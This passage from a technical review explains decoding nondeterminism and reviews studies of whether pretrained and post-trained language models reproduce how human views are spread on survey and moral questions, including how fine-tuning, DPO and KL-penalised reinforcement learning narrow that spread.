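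Most of the other tokens in an answer matter much less, because the grammar or the argument so far makes them almost certain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-text sharpening departs from the model's original distribution mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is very uncertain. Karan and Du connect their method to earlier work on *pivotal tokens*, single tokens that strongly affect whether a solution is correct. This research concerns reasoning problems, but a "Yes" or "No" at the start of a moral answer plausibly has a similar role.

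When a text covers several questions, greedy decoding can produce a combination of views that few authors hold. For example, an essay might give one-token verdicts on ten moral questions, where authors split 60/40 on each and their views on different questions are independent. Greedy decoding gives the majority's verdict all ten times, but only 0.6% of the authors agree with the majority on everything. Sampling at $T = 1$ would produce this set of verdicts 0.6% of the time, and sampling at $T = 0.5$ about 2.5% of the time.

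Aboulalaâ makes the same point about text in general. If the most probable token has a probability of 45% at each of ten steps, unaltered sampling will choose it at all ten steps only about once in 2,900 attempts. He argues that if a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, a program that writes it every time over-represents it.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Online services often give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited digits and rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

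Servers process several users' requests together, in batches, to save time. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server is. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service, even though none of their text enters the user's context. Many people instead blame the unpredictable timing of a chip's parallel processors. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because the calculations that produce a language model's output normally give identical results if a server repeats them on identical requests.

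The company tested this by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of it.

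Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens are almost tied for first place. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two tokens have to be. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, using a common 16-bit number format. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the gap between the two highest scores was below 0.05, which corresponds to a split closer than about 51.2 to 48.8. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

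The size of the error depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, there were 320 changes, and rounding shifted the gap by 0.375 or more at about one position in a thousand. A 60/40 split has a gap of 0.41, so rounding should rarely reverse it. In a 32-bit format there were no changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found almost no variation in 32-bit arithmetic across different chips and batch sizes. It also found that the top two tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

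Even rare changes matter in a long text, because every later token depends on the one that changed. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats. Between 49% and 100% of the prompts gave different texts, depending on the model and the task. One small model gave different texts for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point where the researchers measured the gap between them. With another model, changing the format also switched 19% of the answers to mathematics problems from right to wrong or the reverse.

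Larger batches aren't necessarily more likely to change the greedy output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same output alone, in a batch of 32 and in two batches of 128, but in a batch of 8 the output differed from token 58 onwards. This example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

If "Yes" and "No" are nearly tied as openings, two users who ask the same moral question at temperature zero may get opposite answers because of rounding errors. Counting such answers doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. In the Feynman test, the two continuations must have been close to equally probable for a rounding error to change the result, even though the split was 992 to 8 in favor of "Queens". Sampling at $T = 1$ would have produced both often.

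## Surveys: do pretrained models reproduce human disagreement?

Opinion surveys record what share of respondents chose each answer, so researchers can compare a model's distribution of answers with the survey's. Some questions are plainly moral, such as one from a collection of international polls that asks whether getting a divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

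The experiments put such questions to a model, work out how often it gives each answer, and measure how far the distribution of its answers is from the public's. Some experiments list the options as A, B, C and D and read the probability the model assigns to each letter. Others have the model answer many times in its own words and sort the answers.

### Measuring the distance

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

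$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the meat example, a model that gives each answer a third of the probability is 0.27 away from the authors' 60/30/10 split, and a model that puts all the probability on "fine" is 0.40 away.

Many survey answers have an order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which total variation distance ignores. *Wasserstein distance* accounts for it by measuring how far along the scale the model's probability would have to move to match the public's. Moving 10% of the probability by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving it by three options adds 0.3.

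The two measures can give conflicting results for a model whose answers fall between opposing views. Suppose half of the public strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, on a four-point scale.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Half "somewhat agree", half "somewhat disagree" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

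The model with the mild answers never gives an answer that anyone in this public gave, so its total variation distance is the maximum possible. But its Wasserstein distance is lower than that of a model that copies one side. A low Wasserstein distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has preserved opposing views instead of averaging them.

### Early comparisons and the problem of mere spread

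*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this research by building a test set, OpinionQA, from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey in the United States. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) summarises the OpinionQA results as showing that post-trained models in the GPT-3 and Jurassic families resembled the American public less than the pretrained ones did. Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. They tested only post-trained models, which put most of their probability on a few answers even where people's answers varied widely.

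Sorensen and colleagues call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They expected cross-entropy training to push pretrained models towards this, and compared five of them with their post-trained versions on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Pretrained models don't reliably answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, so the researchers put three example questions with randomly chosen answers before each question. They then averaged the letter probabilities over five such prompts.

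They measured the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Like the other measures, it is zero for identical distributions.

| Model | Pretrained | Pretrained, answers shuffled | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 and 0.52 (two versions) |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
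| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

These are distances to the answers of Americans, and every pretrained model did better than its post-trained counterpart. (The GPT-3 row is doubtful, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the two models in it are versions of each other.)

People disagree about most survey questions, so a model with no information about their views can still come fairly close to their answers by spreading its probability widely. The column of shuffled answers shows how much of the result came from spread alone. For each question, the researchers randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the options, which kept the spread exactly the same but removed any information about which answers are popular.

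Shuffling moved every pretrained model away from the public, by 0.07 to 0.14, so the original answers contained some information. But for Gemma and both sizes of LLaMA2, the shuffled pretrained model was still closer to Americans than the unshuffled post-trained model, so the spread of its answers was enough on its own to make it the closer match. On a separate set of personality questions, shuffling made no difference to the larger LLaMA2.

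The pretrained models' answers were too spread out, with an average entropy of 1.19 to 1.40, compared with 0.99 for Americans. This fits Izzo's finding that models tend to be too uncertain when they fail to match their data. Japanese and American answers to these questions are 0.26 apart, and all five pretrained models were further than that from the American answers.

### When the first option always wins

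An objection to lettered or numbered options came up again in 2026, when Liu and colleagues tested their three pretrained models before fine-tuning them on mixtures of two groups' answers. On OpinionQA questions with numbered options, each model almost always scored the first option highest. The proportion was at least 94.9% in every set of questions and 100% in most. The researchers concluded that such answers can't count as value preferences, because the models hadn't learned to reply in the required format.

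This result concerns only the top answer, which doesn't show the size of the bias in the full distribution. That size matters because a model that gave the first option 28% and three other options 24% each would also choose the first one every time, yet its probabilities would still be useful after correcting for a four-point bias.

But option-order bias can also look like knowledge of public opinion. If the popular answers in a survey tend to come early in the list, a model that favors early letters will do better than its own shuffled version, so Sorensen and colleagues' control can't rule this out. Showing the options in every possible order and averaging the results would cancel the bias, but it could create a false impression of diversity, because a model that always chose the first of four options would end up with 25% for each.

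Pretrained models struggle with the format in other ways too. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that they gave far more invalid replies than instruction-tuned models when the prompt asked for an option's number. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, gave the most invalid replies.

The choice of prompt can even remove the advantage of pretrained models. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a paper on combining several models to represent different communities, also tested the larger LLaMA2 on questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.28 for the pretrained version and 0.29 for the post-trained one. Sorensen and colleagues had found 0.37 and 0.53 for the same pair. The two papers used different samples of questions as well as different prompts, but the drop in the gap from 0.16 to 0.01 is still a reason not to rely on letter probabilities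 alone.

### Interviews in the model's own words

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the problem by not showing the models the options when they answered. They tested three pretrained models and their post-trained versions on 59 four-option questions about economic matters from a September 2019 Pew survey. Their prompt for a pretrained model is the start of an interview transcript, in which an interviewer asks the survey question and the text stops where the participant should reply.

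The researchers drew 100 replies to each question. A separate language model, the judge, matched each reply to one of the four survey options or marked it as unusable. On average, between 79% and 87% of the pretrained models' replies were usable. The judge counted replies that expressed the same view as the same answer even when they opened differently, as with "No", "Not at all" and "I don't think so".

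The judge still chooses from a lettered list, so the order of the options could bias it, although matching a finished reply to an option is easier than giving an opinion. To check the judge, a member of the research team labelled 200 replies by hand. These labels matched the judge's on 74% of the replies, and on 81% of those that both marked as usable.

The researchers ran the test with no description of the participant and with six descriptions: Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income and Protestant. The distances to the real survey answers, averaged over these seven conditions, were as follows.

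| Model | Total variation, pretrained | Total variation, post-trained | Wasserstein, pretrained | Wasserstein, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.443 | 0.643 |

The pretrained models came closer to the public in every condition and on both measures. The post-trained models need an instruction to play a survey participant, so they got different prompts, which might account for part of the gap. But even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, their replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the pretrained models' replies.

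A *uniform guess*, which gives each of the four options 25%, is a better comparison for testing whether pretraining preserves disagreement in the right proportions. Its average total variation distance is 0.271, hardly different from the pretrained models' figures. Across the 21 combinations of model and condition, the pretrained models beat the uniform guess in only 11 on total variation distance, but in 20 on Wasserstein distance.

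Sampling error can't explain distances this large. With about 80 usable replies per question, a model that matched the public exactly would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.07. The judge's errors also add to the measured distances, so the models' true distributions may be somewhat closer to the public's than the table shows. Even so, the distances are about as large as the distance between an even three-way split and a 60/30/10 split, so the models are far from reproducing the public's distribution accurately.

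The contrast between 11 and 20 wins means that the pretrained models often missed the exact option but landed near it. Softening strong opinions into mild ones would produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence for some averaging of positions. The judge may have caused part of it, though, because it was instructed not to infer a stronger answer than the reply stated. If a participant simply called inequality a problem, the judge would probably record a moderate view, even if the same person would have ticked "a very big problem" on a form.

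Grief-Albert and colleagues also read option probabilities directly, as the earlier studies had, for Qwen3 models of several sizes. Pretrained models again matched the public's answers better than post-trained ones at every size. However, the 14-billion-parameter pretrained model was almost as far from the public's answers as a uniform guess, and the researchers suspect its order bias was stronger.

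They also asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Post-trained models were generally better at this, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average total variation distance of 0.142, the lowest of any model on either task. (No pretrained version of Claude is publicly available.) A post-trained model can therefore accurately describe how people's answers are distributed even when its own answers don't follow that distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) finds the same gap and links it to post-training.

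### Do shrunken group differences mean averaging?

The six descriptions of participants form 15 pairs, such as Democrats and Republicans or Protestants and people with high incomes. For each pair, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the distance between the model's two sets of answers with the distance between the real groups' answers. The pretrained models' distances put the pairs in roughly the same order as the survey (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75), but were only 66% to 70% as large as the real ones. The post-trained models roughly doubled the distances, which suggests that their answers followed stereotypes.

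A mixture could shrink the differences between groups without blending any views. Suppose that 80% of Democrats, 40% of Republicans and 60% of the public support a policy. A model that answers as a member of the named party 70% of the time, and as a random member of the public otherwise, would show 74% support among Democrats and 46% among Republicans. The gap would fall from 40 points to 28, even though each answer is one that real people give. Such a model's posterior over authors gives too little weight to the
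statement "I am a Democrat" as evidence about the speaker.

If the model had softened each person's opinion instead, the differences between groups wouldn't necessarily have shrunk. They were measured by total variation distance, under which "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" are as far apart as "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". The distance would shrink only if members of both groups ended up on the same middle option. That could happen on some questions, but a mixture explains the 70% more simply.

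The true shrinkage could be smaller or larger than 30%, because measurement errors can bias the estimate in either direction. If the judge puts some replies in the wrong category at random, the groups look more alike than they are. The judge disagreed with the human annotator on about one usable reply in five, which could account for a good part of the shrinkage. Random sampling makes the groups look further apart. With 80 usable replies each, two groups with identical views would still seem about 0.1 apart on a typical question.

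Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that people can infer very little about an individual from a few demographic traits. A pretrained model given "I am a Democrat" should therefore still produce many kinds of Democrat, and two runs may contradict each other without any error by the model. This explains the variety within each group, but not why the groups moved closer together, since the Democrats in Pew's survey are just as varied.

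### Moral dilemmas

Economic questions have moral content, but they aren't dilemmas. *Modular Pluralism* includes a more direct test using MoralChoice, a set of scenarios by Scherrer and colleagues, each with two possible actions. In the low-ambiguity scenarios one action is clearly better, and in the high-ambiguity ones neither is. The ideal answer puts 100% probability on the better action in a clear case and 50% on each action in an ambiguous one. The distances below are Jensen–Shannon distances from that ideal.

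| Model | Clear cases, pretrained | Clear cases, post-trained | Ambiguous cases, pretrained | Ambiguous cases, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

On ambiguous dilemmas, where neither action is clearly better, all three pretrained models were much closer to an even split than their post-trained versions. Assuming the distances use natural logarithms, pretrained Gemma's distance corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, and post-trained Gemma's corresponds to near certainty about one action.

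A model can also do well on ambiguous cases by being undecided about everything, so the clear cases serve as a control. An even split in every scenario would give a distance of 0 on the ambiguous cases and 0.46 on the clear ones. Pretrained Gemma and Llama 3 weren't undecided about everything, since their distances on clear cases correspond to about 90% for the better action. LLaMA2 came closer to that, with distances that correspond to about 67% for the better action in clear cases and a split of 63 to 37 in ambiguous ones. It barely distinguished between the two, so its excellent result on ambiguous cases is due in large part to indecision. Its post-trained version did worse on both kinds of scenario, and on clear cases it did worse than an even split would have.

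This test has no data on what the public would choose. A dilemma can be hard even if 80% of people would choose the same action, and a model that reproduced that 80/20 split would lose points for it. The results show that pretrained models keep both answers available in difficult moral cases, but not that each answer's probability matches the share of people who would choose it. A newer paper, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), compares models with human moral judgements and groups dilemmas by how much people agreed about them. But it doesn't pair pretrained models with their post-trained versions, so it can't fill this gap.

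### The public did not write the training text

Even a perfect pretrained model would probably fail these tests to some extent, because it would match the shares of views in its training text, not those among the American adults Pew surveys. People may also have changed their minds about the economy between 2019, when the answers used by Grief-Albert and colleagues were collected, and 2024 or 2025, when the models' training text ends.

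The results hint that the web authors whose writing the models learned from may lean left. All three pretrained models beat the uniform guess on total variation distance for Democrats and for very liberal participants, but none did for Republicans or very conservative participants. This is partly because liberals gave more lopsided answers, which a uniform guess matches poorly. But the models were also closer to Democrats (distances of 0.24 to 0.26) than to Republicans (0.28 to 0.30). If a model mixes some of the views of web authors in general into its answers for every group, and those authors lean left, its answers for Republicans will be less accurate than its answers for Democrats.

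Comparing a model with writers directly avoids the mismatch. Kang and colleagues did this with dialogue from five collections, including Reddit threads. If a model has matched the writers, its average loss on their text should equal its average loss on text it generates. The two were nearly equal for pretrained models, while instruction-tuned models had far lower loss on their own text than on human text. This shows that pretrained models have about the right amount of variety, but it can't show that they give each view the right share. A model that gave "fine", "wrong" and "complicated" a probability of one third each would have an average loss of 1.10 nats on both its own answers and the writers' answers, whatever the writers' real split was.

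The best test would be to count the stances in an open training corpus and compare them with the answers of the model trained on it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for politics. They used language models to classify documents sampled from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In Olmo 3's main corpus, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right, and most of the rest had little to do with politics. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was higher for Falcon 2 (2.3) and Pythia (2.6). In a check on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

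This supports the tentative reading of the survey results, because Olmo 3 is one of the models Grief-Albert and colleagues tested. The smaller version's answers were 0.237 away from Democrats' answers and 0.276 from Republicans'. The match is suggestive, but the two groups' answers differ in many other ways, and Qwen3, whose training data Ceron and colleagues did not examine, showed the same pattern.

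Ceron and colleagues then looked at eight policy issues, such as migration, the environment and social welfare. For each issue, they took the number of documents in favour, subtracted the number against, and divided by the total of the two. To get a comparable score for the models, they collected 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, including negated ones, and sampled 30 answers to each version at temperature 1. These variations guard against a model that agrees with everything or reacts to a particular phrase.

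Document and model scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the link was already present in most of the pretrained models. Where the training text leaned more strongly towards one side, the model generally did too. This is the most direct evidence from real corpora that the balance of views in the text carries over to the model, though it concerns political views and is based on counts of documents, not tokens.

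A high correlation doesn't mean the shares match. Suppose 55%, 60% and 65% of the documents on three issues are in favour, and the model supports the same positions in 65%, 80% and 95% of its answers. The correlation would be 1, even though the model had cut the 35% minority on the third issue to 5%. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of distortion in their fine-tuning experiments.

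## Experiments: what post-training does to the spread of views

Sampling at temperature 1 draws exactly from a model's distribution, but post-training changes that distribution. To make an assistant, developers adjust the pretrained model's parameters further, with different text and goals. This is why the assistants' answers in the survey experiments were usually further from the public's than the pretrained models' answers were.

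Post-training often has three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict example answers to users' prompts. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A widely used method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

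### Asking a model to draw from a stated distribution

Jang and colleagues tested how these stages affect a model's ability to vary its answers. Their prompts listed the options and how often the model should choose each one, such as A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They sent each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times at temperature 1. With the 70/30 target, all 200 answers were "A". When the researchers swapped the percentages, all 200 were "B".

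Another prompt specified 1 half of the time, 5 half of the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o gave the same number in every call, so it avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split. When prompted for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt excluded 42, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% of calls.

OpenAI hasn't released the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so the researchers tested open models to see whether post-training was responsible. They used five targets, from a fair coin to an uneven split between five options, and averaged the total variation distance between each target and the models' answers.

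| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that gave every option the same probability would average 0.18 on these targets, and one that always gave the target's most probable answer would average 0.54. So the pretrained models did no better on average than uniform guessing, and the post-trained Qwen model did no better than always giving the most probable answer. Post-training reduced the variety of answers, but the pretrained models weren't good at matching stated proportions to begin with.

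OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer look because its developers released a copy from every stage.

| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so these increases don't show what any stage would do on its own. But Mistral's developers describe its post-training as fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its distance still more than doubled.

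A long period of extra training does not seem to have the same effect by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful control because its developers continued ordinary next-token training of the same pretrained Qwen model on trillions more tokens. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of the model it started from.

The prompts could also have caused part of the gap, since the pretrained models were prompted with three worked examples and the assistants were prompted in a chat format. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues subtracted the pretrained Qwen model's parameters from the post-trained model's, added varying amounts of the difference to the pretrained model, and kept the prompt fixed. The distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%.

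A model might fail to randomise on command and still give varied answers to a moral question, so these results are only indirect evidence about moral views. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions as a described person, 50 times for each combination of person and question. It gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the combinations. Newer models aren't necessarily as rigid. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.29 on the five targets, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

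### The model can still describe the distribution

GPT-4o's average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03 when the prompt asked for the whole distribution at once, either as a list of 20 draws or as a probability for each option. Separate calls produced the lists in nearly the same order, so the entries weren't independent draws. GPT-4o seems to have composed each list to have the right proportions. When the prompt asked for a list with only one entry, GPT-4o again failed to match the target.

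Raising the temperature doesn't restore the split when the model gives one answer per call. With the 70/30 target, the scores of GPT-4o's top two answers were 14.75 nats apart. (Without the instruction to split its answers, the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for variety made it wider.) Temperature divides the gap by $T$, and a 70/30 split requires a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 nats. Even for a gap of 14 nats, this gives

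$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5$$

and for the measured gap it gives 17.4, so the temperature would have to be near 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting, a 14-nat gap becomes a 7-nat gap, and the less probable answer appears about once in 1,100 calls.

A temperature of 17 would be useless anyway, because implausible tokens would get nearly all of the probability.

### Fine-tuning keeps the variety in its own data

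Supervised fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy, the same loss that preserved the spread of views in pretraining, but computes it on different data. The loss is now lowest when the model matches the fine-tuning answers, and it no longer includes the pretraining text.

Suppose a pretrained model has matched a 60/30/10 split between "fine", "wrong" and "complicated" as answers about eating meat. A developer then fine-tunes it on a set of answers that is 3% "fine", 2% "wrong" and 95% "complicated". The model's loss on this set starts at 2.23 nats and reaches its minimum of 0.23 nats only when the model's output matches the new 3/2/95 split. Cross-entropy training still preserves all three views, but the model now answers "complicated" almost every time because almost all of the fine-tuning data does.

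Curated answers are often uniform, because developers write them to a common standard or generate them with one or two other models. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) adds that most instruction tuning concentrates on tasks with a single verifiable answer. Its method instead fine-tunes models on tasks with many valid answers. In principle, a model trained this way would choose evenly among all Asian countries when asked to name one, whereas an ordinary assistant often names the same country every time.

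*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) directly tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during post-training. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

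The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-generated tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. With WildChat, the neutral share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

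Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat model became neutral on immigration because it was fine-tuned on conversations with GPT-3.5, which is known for neutral replies and refusals, and copied its caution. To a user, the model would look as if it had averaged the public's views, but the Alpaca model learned from the same pretraining text with the same loss and didn't become neutral.

Preference training changed stances less, mostly by 20 points or fewer, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27. In the standard dataset the researchers used, the better and worse answers expressed nearly the same stances, so the pairs contained little information about which stance to prefer. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed in stance, preference training changed the models' stances too.

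Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two assistants built from the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how much pairs of answers differed in meaning. The table gives the share of the pretrained model's diversity that remained.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
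|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

The fine-tuning data for Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, came from only two teacher models. Developers then trained Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model, using answers from a wider range of sources. This second round of fine-tuning typically recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. Some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrow model, but the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can widen a distribution as well as narrow it.

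On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity, measured by how similar the answers are in overall meaning, which isn't quite the same as how often they take the same side. According to a separate classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected real differences in stance or just incoherence.

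### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning drops the goal of matching a collection of texts. The model is supposed to earn a high reward, usually without moving too far from the *reference model*, a copy saved before this stage began. If $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's distribution and $R(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

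$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty is normally a reverse KL, and the weight $\beta$ sets its strength. To find the best distribution, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{\zeta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\zeta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log\zeta$. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. For any two answers,

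$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The new log-ratio is the old log-ratio plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight.

Suppose the reference model gives one view a probability of 40% and the opposing view 60%, and the first view's reward is 0.2 higher. The log-ratio of the first view to the second starts at −0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training adds 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the log-ratio rises to 1.59 and the first view's share rises to 83%. A reward advantage of 0.04 would make the two views equally probable.

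The reward can also produce a compromise. If, in the 60/30/10 split, the reward for "complicated" is 0.3 higher than for the other two answers, perhaps because raters like tact, that answer's share rises from 10% to 69% with the same $\beta$. The model would then hedge most of the time, although neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning had averaged anyone's opinions.

### Does the KL penalty cause the collapse?

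*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Developers usually learn a reward from human preferences with a model that assumes that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Inserting this difference into the log-ratio formula raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$.

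If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Their result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

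Their objection is that one number controls two things. The penalty can be split into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

where the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ keeps the model's answers plausible to the reference model, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the reward have more effect also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy a separate weight, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the raters' odds enter the result unchanged, so an 80/20 split stays 80/20 if the reference model is neutral.

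When they trained Mistral models with 7 billion parameters this way, a larger $\alpha$ made the answers more varied with less damage to fluency than a higher sampling temperature did. Quality still fell when $\alpha$ was large, and the best results lay between the usual method and full proportionality. The researchers suspect that noise in the ratings is one reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in one of their datasets, and if much of that was carelessness, giving extra weight to the majority cleans up the data. This argument for favoring the majority is weaker for moral questions, where the disagreement is often real.

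GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, but they reject the common explanation that a reverse-KL penalty is mode-seeking and a forward-KL penalty would be mode-covering. Like Amos, they say those labels describe models too simple to match their target. They argue that what matters for a language model is whether the target itself has several peaks.

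With a forward-KL penalty, the best distribution is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The view that starts at 40% and has a reward advantage of 0.2 then ends up with these shares.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 87% |
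| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 97% |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that which view dominates depends much more on the strength of the KL penalty than on its direction. The direction does affect whether the other view survives. At $\beta = 0.01$, the losing view keeps a probability of 3% under forward KL but only about three in a billion under reverse KL. The ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists the type of penalty, its strength, the reward and the reference model among the factors that set the target.

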